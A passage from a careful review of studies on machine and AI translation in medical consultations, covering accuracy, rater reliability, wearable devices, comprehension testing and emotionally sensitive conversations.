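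On the six doctor's lines of one script, one rater gave the app five 1s and a 2 for confidence, an average of 1.17. No rater's average for meaning on such lines was below 4.0, so this clinician thought the app had conveyed the meaning well but would hardly have relied on it. Even without these scores, the shortfall in confidence on doctors' lines would be between 0.44 and 0.52 instead of 0.62, which is still above the margin.

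An experiment with conference interpreting shows that the voice alone can have this effect. In *Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting*, Collados Aís (2016) describes how 18 language teachers and students at the University of Granada rated a lively and a monotonous version of the same interpretation, with identical wording. One group heard the monotonous version first and the other second. Ratings of accuracy hardly differed (by 0 and 0.17 points on a five-point scale), but listeners rated the interpreter as less reliable in the monotonous version, by 1.23 and 1.00 points. The pattern is very similar to the one in Houston, although these listeners were language specialists hearing a human interpreter, and clinicians may react differently to a machine.

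The clinicians' low confidence is therefore weak evidence that LingualAI's translations were dangerous, but their unease may still have been reasonable. The app scored half a point lower than the interpreters on clarity, meaning whether every word was easy to hear and understand. A patient who misses a word in an instruction is at risk even if the translation was correct. A flat voice may also do more harm in a distressing conversation than in a medication review. And 33 good translations are little reason to rely on an app for the next thousand, while a certified interpreter has at least passed an examination.

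It is also unclear how much a better voice would help. Singh and colleagues attribute the largest gap, in fluency, to the synthetic speech. But the fluency question on the form was whether the phrasing sounded natural and avoided awkward or literal constructions. That is mostly about wording, which a new voice would not improve. The raters probably had the voice in mind all the same. The app lost much less on grammar and vocabulary, and the problems that stood out in the comments and recordings were monotonous intonation, abrupt phrasing and irregular pacing. In "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?", for example, the pauses or emphasis were in the wrong places.

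The researchers could separate the effect of the voice from that of the translation by having the app's synthetic voice read the interpreters' translations and an interpreter read the app's. If raters' confidence depended mainly on the voice, the interpreters' translations would lose most of their advantage when the app read them. The researchers could also use their existing data to check whether raters had less confidence in the lines they had marked down for meaning.

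Synthetic voices are improving quickly. If clinicians' confidence in the app depends mainly on its voice, a more natural voice will make them trust it more without making its translations more accurate. They might then check its output less often.

### Easy lines

The scripts consist of complete sentences, with no hesitations or interruptions. Three of the patients' 15 lines are only two or three words long, such as "Está bien" ("All right"), and even a poor app would probably translate those correctly. Real speech, such as the passages that Feinberg and colleagues used, is harder to translate.

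Like the LingualAI study, Lee and colleagues tested speech without hesitations. Downie and Moorkens attribute the apps' poor results in Lee's study partly to hesitations, but Lee and colleagues only suggested that hesitant speech might cause further trouble. Hesitations therefore do not explain why those apps failed and LingualAI passed.

At least three quarters of the scores for meaning in the LingualAI study were 5, the highest possible. When a line is so easy that both translations get full marks, it pulls the average difference towards zero. This would make it harder to show that one side is better in an ordinary comparison, but it makes it easier for the app to pass a non-inferiority test. Singh and colleagues could have checked for this by including a translation system known to be weak. If that system had also passed, it would have shown that the scripts were too easy. The large gap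 in fluency shows that raters were willing to give low scores, but not that the lines were hard enough to expose errors of meaning.

### The raters

The raters often disagreed. Their overall agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Singh and colleagues explain that the clinicians had different standards and were given no training session, because the researchers wanted their first impressions.

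The low alpha, which indicates weak agreement between raters, only partly undermines the comparison, because every clinician rated both the app and the interpreters, so a strict rater was strict with both. Alpha also tends to be lower when most scores are 5, because the scores vary little. Agreement was somewhat better on terminology (0.41) and meaning (0.37) than on clarity (0.25). Still, a close result, such as the one for vocabulary, is weak evidence of a difference between the app and the interpreters.

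The number of raters fell from eight to four, which Singh and colleagues attributed to fatigue and the time the task took. The raters were volunteer clinicians who had to give 24 separate scores for each line. With fewer raters, the chest pain script, where a mistranslation could have been most dangerous, contributed only 44 of the 209 comparisons. The four who rated it may also have been unusually patient or unusually interested in the app.

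Because the raters were anonymous, nobody could tell which scores on different scripts came from the same person. The main test treated the 38 pairs of averages as independent although they came from only nine people, so the published limits are probably too narrow. Those limits also mostly reflect how much clinicians differed when judging the same 33 lines, which makes them a poor guide to how the app would translate other sentences.

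The blinding was weak as well. The form stated that AI had made one translation in each pair, and the app used the same synthetic voice throughout, so a rater who recognised it on the first line could recognise it on all the others. Singh and colleagues argue that this would have counted against the app, which would make its passes more convincing. Such a bias is likely in the ratings of voice and confidence but less certain in those of meaning, because clinicians who volunteer to test an AI translator may well want it to succeed.

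None of the raters were patients. The clinicians knew both languages and the medical terms, and they heard the original before each translation, so they could follow a badly pronounced sentence much more easily. A patient hears only the Spanish, and may be in pain and not know what "eustachian tubes" are. The study would have come closer to measuring whether the app works if patients had heard the recordings without the English and explained in their own words what they should do.

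### Speed, cost and supervision by interpreters

LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per message, counted from the start of the spoken sentence to playback of the translation. Singh and colleagues say this falls within a typical conversational pause, which is hard to believe. But the average message had about 14 words, which take five or six seconds to say, so the wait after the speaker finished may have been closer to four seconds.

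They estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs 3 to 4 cents with the app, compared with $6.90 for a telephone interpreter and $10.60 for a video interpreter. Their calculation lists no charge for speech recognition, speech synthesis or the translation model's output, so the real cost is probably higher, though still far below an interpreter's fee.

Singh and colleagues propose that the app handle routine instructions, clarifications and checks that the patient has understood, without replacing interpreters. An interpreter would take over for high-stakes decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms and low-confidence translations, or whenever someone asked. Interpreters could also follow the conversation live and correct the app's translations.

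They have not tested this arrangement, and much of the saving could disappear in practice. If an interpreter follows the whole of every conversation, the hospital still has to pay for one. The arrangement saves money only if one interpreter supervises several conversations at once or joins when called. Calling an interpreter at the right moment depends partly on the software detecting its own errors, which it may fail to do. It is also odd to treat checking a patient's understanding as a low-risk task. If the patient repeats the wrong dose and the app translates it as the right one, the doctor loses what may be the last chance to notice the mistake.

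## ChatGPT and wearable translators: recorded and mock consultations

Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI on scripted lines without hesitations. A study in Taiwan used real speech from doctors and patients, including stumbles, and one in Philadelphia timed whole mock appointments using earbuds and smart glasses. Nobody in either study depended on the translation for their care, which limits how far the scores apply to real visits.

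### ChatGPT on recorded consultations

In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 outpatient consultations in Chinese, ten in cardiology and ten in lung medicine. They transcribed all 2,450 utterances, including repetitions and unfinished sentences, and translated them into Japanese with three tools.

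The tools received different input. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, received the typed transcript with instructions that explained who was speaking and in which kind of clinic. Google Translate received only the transcript. For UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, a research assistant read the transcript aloud. UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, and its output matched Google Translate's exactly for 87% of the utterances, so the study comes close to comparing only two translators. It also provides little evidence about speech recognition, because only UD Talk received speech, and all of it was one trained person reading.

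An investigator looked through the translations and chose 40 utterances for rating, leaving out any that all three tools had translated identically. Eight medical interpreters scored how accurately these 40 were translated, from 0 to 5. Fourteen Japanese people living in Taiwan scored their satisfaction with the translations of 25 utterances on the same scale. The raters apparently read the translations in a questionnaire, so they judged text rather than speech.

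| Median score (range of the middle half) | ChatGPT | Google Translate | UD Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rated by interpreters | 5 (4–5) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Satisfaction, rated by lay people | 5 (4–5) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |

(The published table prints ChatGPT's satisfaction score under UD Talk, but the text and abstract both give the 5 to ChatGPT.)

The gap is large, but it may not be typical of the consultations. The investigator chose the 40 utterances after seeing the translations, and Chao and colleagues give no rule for the choice. Someone looking for informative examples may well pick lines that one tool got badly wrong. A random sample would have avoided this risk. Leaving out identical translations can't have mattered much, since ChatGPT and Google Translate agreed exactly on only 119 of the 2,450 utterances. Chao and colleagues also don't say whether the raters knew which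 tool had produced which translation.

They report excellent agreement among the interpreters, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.942. This is a different statistic from the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 in the LingualAI study, and it rises with the number of raters. With eight raters, it corresponds to an average correlation between any two of them of roughly

$$\bar r=\frac{0.942}{8-7\cdot 0.942}\approx 0.67.$$

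So the interpreters ranked the translations fairly similarly, but they did not necessarily give them the same scores.

One published example shows both why raters liked ChatGPT and why a clinician might be wary of it. A relative began to say that a patient's kidney index was very bad, stumbled on the word "index" and started again, then added that he really couldn't have any more injections. In Chinese, the first syllable of "index" also means "finger". Google Translate produced a sentence about the patient's finger and the index finger of his kidney. ChatGPT ignored the false start and correctly referred to his kidney function.

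But in ChatGPT's Japanese sentence, the relative also says that someone told them he must not have more injections, which isn't in the Chinese. This turns a relative's plea into a report of what sounds like medical advice, and a doctor might act on it. Chao and colleagues present this translation as the correct one. Their interpreters praised ChatGPT for clarifying implicit meaning and restructuring fragmented sentences. That is useful, but it risks adding something the speaker didn't mean, and a plausible addition is much harder to notice than an obvious mistranslation such as the kidney with an index finger.

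The study also tested translation in only one direction. A Japanese patient in Taiwan would need the doctor's Chinese translated into Japanese but would answer in Japanese, and none of the tools was tested on translating from Japanese. The results therefore don't show how well the doctor would understand the patient.

GPT-4o is old by late 2026, but newer language models also did better than conventional translation software in a test. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, compared ten systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles. All the language models except the smallest did better than the dedicated translators, which included Google Translate.

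Some of this advantage came from the instructions. On difficult lines, seven of the systems met 36.4% of the criteria when told only to translate, 40.3% when also told about the situation, and 51.3% when fully briefed on the purpose and the two cultures. Chao's instructions mainly described the situation, so they probably explain only a small part of ChatGPT's lead. Haznitrama and Oh used written dialogue with no medical focus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was both one of the systems tested and the main judge. Their results and Chao's can help a hospital decide which translators to try, but they don't show how often a consultation would go wrong.

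### Satisfaction when the rater is not the patient

Chao's lay raters judged how clear, understandable and usable each translation seemed, but they were not themselves waiting for a diagnosis or deciding whether to accept an injection. A patient rating an appointment is also likely to consider whether the doctor listened and whether the visit helped.

Unlike most of the patients in Geneva, Chao's raters didn't have to worry about offending a doctor, and they readily gave low scores. Their ratings are therefore probably better than patients' ratings for comparing tools. But they can't show whether a patient would have felt able to mention an embarrassing symptom through the app, or would have gone home knowing which tablets to stop.

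The raters may also have been better than most patients at spotting errors. Thirteen of the 14 had lived in Taiwan for more than ten years, so many of them probably knew some Chinese, and the questionnaire seems to have included the original. A Japanese tourist would have only the translation, and might be satisfied with one that was fluent but wrong. The close match between lay people's and interpreters' scores is therefore weak evidence that satisfaction can be used to judge accuracy.

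Satisfaction with sample sentences may not predict which tool people would use either. Ten of the 14 recommended ChatGPT, but seven also recommended Google Translate, despite its median score of 2.

### AirPods and Meta glasses in mock appointments

Anisman, Pudik and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology*, tested devices that translate while the other person is still talking. They wrote scripts for three appointments at a nose and sinus clinic, about nosebleeds, chronic sinusitis, and sinusitis with nasal polyps. One script also included consent for surgery. Medical translators played both the doctors and the patients, using Apple AirPods, Meta's smart glasses or an in-person interpreter. (The paper calls the earbuds "AirPods 3", but Apple doesn't list that model as supporting live translation, and the price given is for the AirPods Pro 3.)

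Medical interpreters scored each translated sentence from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on four qualities. An error counted as clinically significant if its severity score was 3 or lower.

| | AirPods, Spanish | Meta glasses, Spanish | AirPods, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences scored | 116 | 116 | 91 |
| Fluency | 4.94 | 4.62 | 4.71 |
| Adequacy | 4.86 | 4.65 | 4.47 |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.49 | 4.32 |
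| Severity | 4.91 | 4.71 | 4.59 |
| Clinically significant errors | 2 (1.7%) | 7 (6.0%) | 9 (9.9%) |
| Average length of appointment (minutes) | 5.62 | 7.18 | 6.18 |
| Average length with an interpreter (minutes) | 8.34 | 8.34 | 7.76 |

The glasses could not translate Mandarin at the time. Meta's *How to use live translation on AI glasses* now lists Mandarin among the languages that need an internet connection.

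Three Mandarin appointments contained nine significant errors, an average of three in just over six minutes, despite a reassuring average severity score of 4.59 out of 5. Some errors were obvious, such as "liberty disease" for "liver disease", and a patient would probably ask what that meant. In another case, much like the invented ibuprofen example, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction, which a patient might have no reason to question.

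The AirPods scored significantly better than the glasses on all four qualities, but the difference in clinically significant errors could be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how many sentences both devices got wrong). The gap between Spanish and Mandarin is harder to attribute to chance, but four interpreters shared the grading, and those who graded Mandarin may have been stricter. Nobody scored the in-person interpreter, so the study can't show whether either device was less accurate than a human interpreter.

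AirPods shortened the Spanish appointments by 2.7 minutes, about a third of the 8.34 minutes they took with an interpreter. When an interpreter waits for the speaker to finish and then repeats everything, repetition takes up to half the appointment, or about 4.2 minutes. Translation that overlaps with the original speech can remove some of that time, which explains much of the saving.

A real appointment would probably save less. The actors followed a script and worked as medical translators, so they could carry on after a bad translation. A real patient who heard "liberty disease" would have to stop and ask what it meant, and one who heard a reversed instruction might leave believing it. Anisman and colleagues note that the appointments were short and took place under ideal conditions.

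The actors also rated usability on a standard 100-point questionnaire, on which 68 is the usual threshold for adequate. AirPods scored 92.5 and the glasses 50. Anisman and colleagues suggest that the glasses were less intuitive and did not block out other sound. These ratings may be a poor guide to how easy either device would be for an older patient in pain who had never used one.

### What changes without a button

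In the study by Hudelson and Chappuis, clinicians tapped a button and took turns speaking with the patient. Fantinuoli (2026) calls this consecutive machine interpreting in *Bridging the Usability Gap*. Meta's glasses interpret simultaneously. They translate every few words without waiting for a complete phrase, with a delay of about 2.7 seconds, according to Jaloza in *Speaking Our Languages*, Meta's account of developing the feature.

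Continuous translation avoids mistimed taps, but the software has to detect where each sentence ends. *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*, a British consumer test by Which?, reports that the app sometimes mistook a natural pause or a breath for the start of a new sentence. This may happen more with breathless patients, because they pause often.

Errors may also become harder to notice and repair. A doctor may already be on the next sentence when the patient frowns at the last one, and neither may know which words caused the confusion. By the time a doctor spots "can" instead of "can't" in the transcript, the patient may already have heard the wrong instruction. Fantinuoli points out that current systems usually give their most probable output without indicating that it could be wrong.

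Listeners may also hear two voices at once. According to Apple's *Live Translation on AirPods expands to the EU* (2025), noise cancellation lowers the other person's voice, but the Which? testers still found the overlap distracting. In a clinic, the doctor may also hear less of the pain or fear in a patient's voice if it is lowered.

An experiment on virtual meetings suggests that people can miss a lot even when the translation is accurate. Geleta, Sodoma and Gamper (2025), in *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings*, had 47 Microsoft employees listen to short work conversations in languages they didn't know. Bilingual speakers had recorded accurate English versions, which the researchers played with a delay over the quieter original. Listeners answered about 60% of questions correctly when the English played equally in both ears, as in most commercial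 translators, and 76% when each English voice seemed to come from the speaker's position on the screen. Thirty-three of the 47 complained about the delay or the overlapping voices.

The experiment didn't test listeners on the same conversations with one voice at a time, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the overlap. Following two strangers on a screen is also probably harder than following one doctor in the same room. Even so, every one of these translations would get full marks on accuracy scores like Anisman's, although the listeners missed much of the content. Some users of a different live translation tool asked for a push-to-talk button, according to feedback in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025).

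A clinic with only one pair of earbuds would not get continuous translation in both directions. Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* explains that a person without supported AirPods can read the translation on the wearer's iPhone, or listen to it after the wearer presses Play. If the doctor wears the earbuds, a patient who can't read has to wait for the doctor to press Play. The time savings in Philadelphia depended on having two devices and two smartphones for each appointment.

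### Ouvia: asking what the listener understood

None of these ratings shows whether a listener came away with the right information. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, tested this with a four-step procedure:

1. An English speaker (the sender) reads out a request of about 40 to 60 words, and software translates it into Portuguese. In one example, a pharmacy customer has had allergies for five days and takes a 10 mg cetirizine tablet every morning.
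2. A native Portuguese speaker reads the translation and answers up to ten questions about important details, such as doses, symptoms and times.
3. Someone who knows both languages marks the answers and scores the translation as a whole.
4. The sender rates their satisfaction with the translation, their trust in it and their willingness to rely on it, each from 1 to 5. They do this once when they have seen only the Portuguese text, and again after learning the results of the previous two steps.

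The study involved 174 senders, 60 receivers and 69 bilingual validators, and collected 1,738 sets of ratings on healthcare and everyday requests. The senders were white Americans, Black Americans and native Hindi speakers who also spoke English. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the three ratings into one usability score.

| Senders | Score before seeing the results | Score after | Share scoring 4 or more after |
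|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

The "before" scores resemble a doctor's satisfaction with a translation into a language the doctor doesn't know. Hindi speakers at first gave slightly higher ratings than Black Americans, although the validators rated the quality of Hindi speakers' translations lowest of the three groups. Hindi speakers' ratings fell below those of Black Americans only after they saw how the receivers answered. A survey of satisfaction alone would not have shown that the software was serving Hindi speakers worse.

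The questions also revealed problems that an overall quality score could miss. Among the third of translations that validators rated highest, usability rose by about 3 points from the worst to the best result on the questions, but by only 0.3 points from the worst to the best overall score. This makes sense because a fluent translation can still give the wrong dose. Some of the link came from the procedure, since senders knew how the receivers had answered before giving their final ratings. Attanasio and colleagues reply that senders also saw the overall score, which had less influence. But senders probably find it easier to react to a wrong answer about their own medicine than to a number out of 100.

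Attanasio and colleagues suggest that a system might be ready for use when receivers answer about 91% of the questions correctly. That is too lenient for medicine, because it allows nearly one important detail in ten to be wrong. A hospital could instead require every answer about allergies, doses and prohibitions to be correct, in line with Hussein's proposal that certain failures should block deployment.

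The questions can also miss additions because they cover only what was in the original. A reader of ChatGPT's version of the relative's plea would correctly answer that the patient should have no more injections, but nobody would think to ask who had given that advice.

The finding that only about half of the translations were usable doesn't apply directly to apps in clinics. Attanasio and colleagues used four open-weight systems, and the best two scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on usability than the weakest. All the participants were playing roles. Senders read fluent text in quiet surroundings, which made the task easier, and receivers read the translations instead of hearing them.

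The procedure is more useful to a hospital than these percentages. Staff could record their own common instructions, play the app's translations to native speakers who don't know the original language, and ask them what they would do next. The listeners should hear each translation at normal speed, as a patient would. The test should also include patients' answers translated into the staff's language.

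## Emotional, intimate and culturally loaded conversations

Guidance usually recommends only professional interpreters for sensitive conversations, such as telling a patient that her cancer has returned or asking whether her husband hits her. The reasons are plausible, but they rest mainly on what patients and clinicians expect, because hardly anyone has tested an app in such conversations. Understanding is also harder to check here than with a translated instruction, where native speakers can show they have understood by saying which tablets they would take. Some patients, however, would rather discuss an embarrassing symptom through a machine than in front of a stranger.

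### What surgical patients in Boston preferred

Gezzer Ortega and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston asked 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients to compare an AI interpreter with a human interpreter on video, and published the results in *NEJM Catalyst*. The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, describes the method in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026). Patients first filled in questionnaires about their adaptation to US culture, involvement in their own care and skill with digital health tools. They then watched standardised, simulated postoperative consultations, some with the AI and some with the human interpreter, and researchers interviewed them about both.

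Patients' preferences depended on the conversation. Paone (2026) notes in *Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools* that the interviewers didn't ask for one overall favourite.

| | AI interpreter | Human interpreter on video |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for | Routine or urgent exchanges with little emotion | Emotional, complex or high-stakes conversations |
| Reasons | Speed, convenience, privacy, speaking directly to the clinician | Empathy, cultural nuance, human connection |
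| Doubts | Dialect, emotion, cultural context | Delays, interruptions, whether the message came across faithfully |

Patients also liked the AI for its "literal translation" in simple situations, according to Paone, although critics of these apps usually complain that they are too literal. A patient who speaks no English can't check the app's translation or an interpreter's, and may worry that an interpreter is leaving things out. A machine that seems to translate word for word may therefore feel safer. That trust can be misplaced, since in the Taiwanese study ChatGPT added what appeared to be medical advice to a relative's plea.

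Showing everyone standardised scenes made the comparison fairer, because it kept patients from comparing an easy appointment through the AI with a difficult one through an interpreter. But the patients were watching other people's consultations. Watching an actor discuss a wound isn't frightening, so their views on frightening conversations were partly predictions. They might also have rated an interpreter in the room more highly than one on a screen.

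The sample also limits the findings. Digital Journal's *Overcoming the healthcare language barrier with AI* reports that the researchers selected the 23 patients purposively, for their relevance to the question rather than at random. Interviews with such a sample can reveal patients' reasons but don't reliably show how common each reason is. All the patients spoke Spanish, which apps translate relatively well. A Burmese speaker might see less advantage in the AI even for a routine appointment.

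Ortega's team proposes a hybrid service that uses both AI and remote interpreters, depending on how sensitive and urgent the conversation is and what the patient wants. The patients cared a great deal about choosing how to communicate, which came up across the interviews, according to Mass General Brigham's later account of the study, *Lost in Translation* (2026).

The team has proposed this service but not tested it, and its three criteria can conflict. A woman who arrives at three in the morning with a miscarriage needs help that is both immediate and sensitive, and the app may have to do until an interpreter answers. A conversation can also become sensitive halfway through. A doctor who is checking a list of medicines may learn that the patient stopped taking them because she no longer sees the point of living. A hybrid service would therefore need a rule for choosing between the app and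 an interpreter at the start, and interpreters who can join within minutes.

### Intimate subjects in Geneva

In Hudelson and Chappuis's Geneva study, patients said whether they would prefer an interpreter, the app or either for "intimate or private matters". Of the 30 who answered, 23 chose the app or said that both were acceptable, and seven chose the interpreter. Speakers of European languages were more likely to accept the app (18 of 22) than speakers of other languages (5 of 8).

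The published figure combines patients who preferred the app with patients who didn't mind, so we can't tell from it how many actively wanted the app. At least one did, a man with prostate problems who said he would feel more at ease discussing his symptoms with his doctor through it.

There are also 22 consultations with no recorded answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 87%. Answers were missing more often for non-European languages (10 of 18) than for European ones (12 of 34). Correcting for this makes little difference. If the missing patients had answered like the others in their language group, the share would be

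$$\frac{34\cdot\frac{18}{22}+18\cdot\frac{5}{8}}{52}\approx 0.75$$

instead of 0.77. As with the other patient questions, clinicians may also have skipped this one when the app was working badly. At least 12 patients said whether they would use the app again but have no recorded answer about intimate matters, so a simple lack of time can't easily explain all the gaps.

The clinicians, by contrast, thought the app suited factual exchanges, such as acute problems, medicine checks, follow-up appointments and simple examinations. Two wrote that they found it difficult to use for emotional discussions. Some also thought the short turns would make it slow and difficult to build a relationship with a patient or learn what an illness meant in the patient's life.

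Hudelson and Chappuis had steered the clinicians away from emotional consultations, so the clinicians were mostly judging conversations they hadn't attempted. The two written comments suggest that a few consultations became emotional anyway, but the study didn't measure how the app performed in them.

The patients' and clinicians' views are compatible, because an intimate subject need not be distressing. A rash in the groin is embarrassing, but the doctor may need only a few facts about it, and the patient may mainly want fewer people to hear them. A patient told she has a serious cancer may not be embarrassed, but she may want someone in the room who understands her language and can see how she is taking the news.

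In an interview for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025), one Mandarin-speaking caregiver said "AI is cold" and "human is warm", but also thought that people might find sensitive subjects easier to discuss without a human interpreter. Only a few of the 20 caregivers and 22 clinicians interviewed made the point about sensitive subjects.

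The largest set of interviews comes from mental health care. In *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers*, Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026) spoke to 175 patients, clinicians, interpreters and others in Germany, South Africa, Romania, the Netherlands and China. Most thought that translation tools could not convey empathy or warmth. One interpreter said that the presence of a living person creates a different kind of trust. Interpreters have an obvious interest in defending their role, but clinicians made similar points, and one estimated that psychosocial work is 80% relationship. However, one patient in Germany found translation apps better than having someone physically present.

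An interpreter's presence can harm some patients. *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, a study of public mental health care in Qatar, describes how interpreters' presence increased mistrust, and sometimes distress, particularly among patients with paranoia. Familiarity with the interpreter may help others. In *Telehealth Care for People With Serious Illnesses*, Cantonese and Spanish speakers felt more comfortable and worried less about privacy when they had a long relationship with the same interpreter.

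An app gives the patient privacy from an interpreter, but a company may process or store what she says. One person Kreienbrinck and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands worried about where patients' accounts of rape might end up. A patient who prefers the app because nobody else is in the room may not have thought about this, and the Geneva question didn't mention it.

The hardest subjects are both intimate and distressing, such as a sexual assault or a diagnosis of HIV. Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, are especially concerned about apps in conversations about reproductive health and sexually transmitted infections, because these need both accuracy and compassion. But a patient may not want a third person to hear these conversations. A telephone interpreter in another city, who never sees the patient or learns her name, could offer much of the app's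 privacy and still recognise distress. Before raising the subject, the clinician can ask the patient whether she would prefer the app or the interpreter.

### What a correct translation can leave out

An app can translate every word of an emotional conversation correctly and still lose something that matters, most obviously prosody. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that even evaluations of speech-to-speech systems have mostly measured translation quality, the naturalness of the speech and its similarity to the speaker's voice.

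Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *STEB*, measured how well speech translation preserves emotion. They ran Chinese and English recordings from sources such as dramas, interviews and news through six translation systems. Software described the emotion in the original and translated speech, and a language model scored how well the two descriptions matched, from 1 to 5. Cascades scored between 1.67 and 1.73, although they translated the words best. Systems designed to translate speech more directly scored between 3.10 and 3.82. Specifying which emotion the cascade's synthetic voice should express made almost no difference. No system scored above 2.31 for preserving sounds such as laughter, crying and audible breathing.

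These scores probably exaggerate the loss in a consultation, because a doctor sitting opposite a patient can still hear her voice shake and see her cry. But the translation comes later, so the doctor may not know which words made her cry. Kreienbrinck and colleagues point out that this delay separates words from facial expressions and makes it harder for doctor and patient to feel in tune. The patient has the same difficulty when the doctor says "I'm so sorry" with obvious concern, and she hears the translation in a level synthetic voice after the doctor's expression has changed. In Houston, too, LingualAI was further behind the interpreters on prosody and cultural appropriateness than on meaning.

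Hesitations also convey emotion, so removing them can change how people judge the speaker's feelings. In a separate experiment on the telephone conversations from *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, 18 people judged the speakers' emotions. For each stretch of speech, some raters heard the recording, others read a transcript with the hesitations, and others read a clean transcript. Removing the hesitations made speakers seem more distressed, raising the average rated intensity of sadness by 0.29 and of fear by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. Raters also agreed more often about whether the emotion was positive or negative when they read the clean transcript (67.3%, against about 60.5% for the other two versions).

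The effects were small, and a second analysis partly conflicted with the first, since the transcripts with hesitations received the largest share of negative labels. None of the speakers were patients, and no translation was involved. Still, the experiment points to a possible drawback of the usual advice to speak in complete sentences. If a doctor asks about thoughts of suicide, a patient who has learned to prepare a tidy sentence before tapping the microphone may answer "No" when she would otherwise have said "Well, I... no, not really", and the doctor would miss her hesitation.

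Indirect wording is also hard to translate. Suppose a Mexican woman comes for a check-up three weeks after an operation, and the doctor asks how things are at home. She looks down and says, "Pues... bien, más o menos. Es que... ya no quiero dar lata." The app translates this, in an even voice, as "Fine, more or less. I just don't want to be a nuisance anymore."

This is a good translation, even of the idiom "dar lata", which is literally "to give tin". But the doctor could easily take the answer as politeness, or as a sign that the patient doesn't want another appointment. She may instead mean that she feels like a burden to her family, which can be a warning sign of suicidal thoughts. Her pauses and lowered voice point towards this more serious meaning, but the app's version has neither.

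An interpreter who noticed them could translate the sentence and then tell the doctor, "That phrase can mean that she feels like a burden. You may want to ask her about it." The interpreter should not translate the sentence as "I don't want to live", because the patient did not say that.

A doctor using the app can still find this out without the prompt. She saw the patient look down, and she can ask, "Do you feel that you are a burden to your family?", which an app can translate well. But she first has to suspect that there is something to ask about, and she may not if she has just received a fluent and slightly cheerful answer.

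Cultures have their own ways of describing distress, which researchers call idioms of distress, and these can be harder to translate. *Impact of the increased asylum seeker population*, a study of a British mental health crisis service, gives English examples such as "a weight on my shoulders" and "a pain in the neck". A doctor given a word-for-word translation might examine the patient's spine. Professional interpreters on the telephone can lose such nuances too, according to the study, especially because they can't see the patient.

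Fantinuoli argues that current systems have no principled way of dealing with cultural differences. They may correctly translate the Italian "In bocca al lupo" ("Into the wolf's mouth") as "Good luck", because the phrase is common in their training data. But they don't work out what a particular listener knows or when a phrase needs explaining. This may be a little too pessimistic about the newest language models. In the subtitle experiment by Haznitrama and Oh, language models did better on difficult lines after a full briefing on the purpose and the two cultures, though they still missed nearly half of the criteria. A hospital could supply such a briefing.

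Medical interpreters also act as cultural mediators under professional guidelines cited in *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Performance of Check In*, a study about preparing interpreters for conversations about serious illness. An interpreter may tell the doctor that a family expects to hear bad news before the patient does, and explain to the family why the hospital wants to speak to the patient first. *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters* summarises the views of twelve intensive care nurses in Minnesota, who saw interpreters as cultural brokers who built trust. But they preferred interpreters in the room to those on video, and liked to have a relative there as well in case the interpreting lost some nuance.

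### Lopez Vera's case against routine replacement

Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, argues that hospitals should not routinely replace qualified interpreters with AI. The argument starts from the kinds of error described above. Apps can turn cautious advice into a definite statement, make an urgent instruction sound optional, or translate the same term differently within a conversation. Their output also sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, which Lopez Vera calls a "confidence illusion". An interpreter, by contrast, can say that a phrase was unclear.

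Speakers of Indigenous and other less common languages face the greatest risk from these errors, because systems work best in languages with plenty of training data. Lopez Vera argues that if hospitals treat an app as equivalent to an interpreter, they will make a lower standard of care normal for people who don't speak English and widen existing inequalities.

In an invented example in the article, a patient uses an idiom to describe tightness in the chest. The app translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the doctor decides that it isn't serious. An interpreter would have asked what the patient meant and conveyed the urgency. Lopez Vera doesn't give the phrase or the language. The example isn't very convincing as a failure of translation alone, because chest discomfort is a well-known symptom of heart disease and a careful doctor would ask more about it. The case of the woman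 who doesn't want to be a nuisance is more worrying, since her answer gives the doctor less reason to ask more.

One argument for automatic translation in these conversations is that many patients wouldn't get an interpreter anyway. In *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), patient navigators, who help people use the US health system, described clinics so stretched that patients wait a long time for an interpreter or have to rebook. They thought AI could fill the gap. A Pashto-speaking caregiver told Ficerai-Garland and colleagues that nobody could find an interpreter for a doctor's visit about a daughter's severe tooth pain. The caregiver typed everything into Google Translate, describing it as "our only option."

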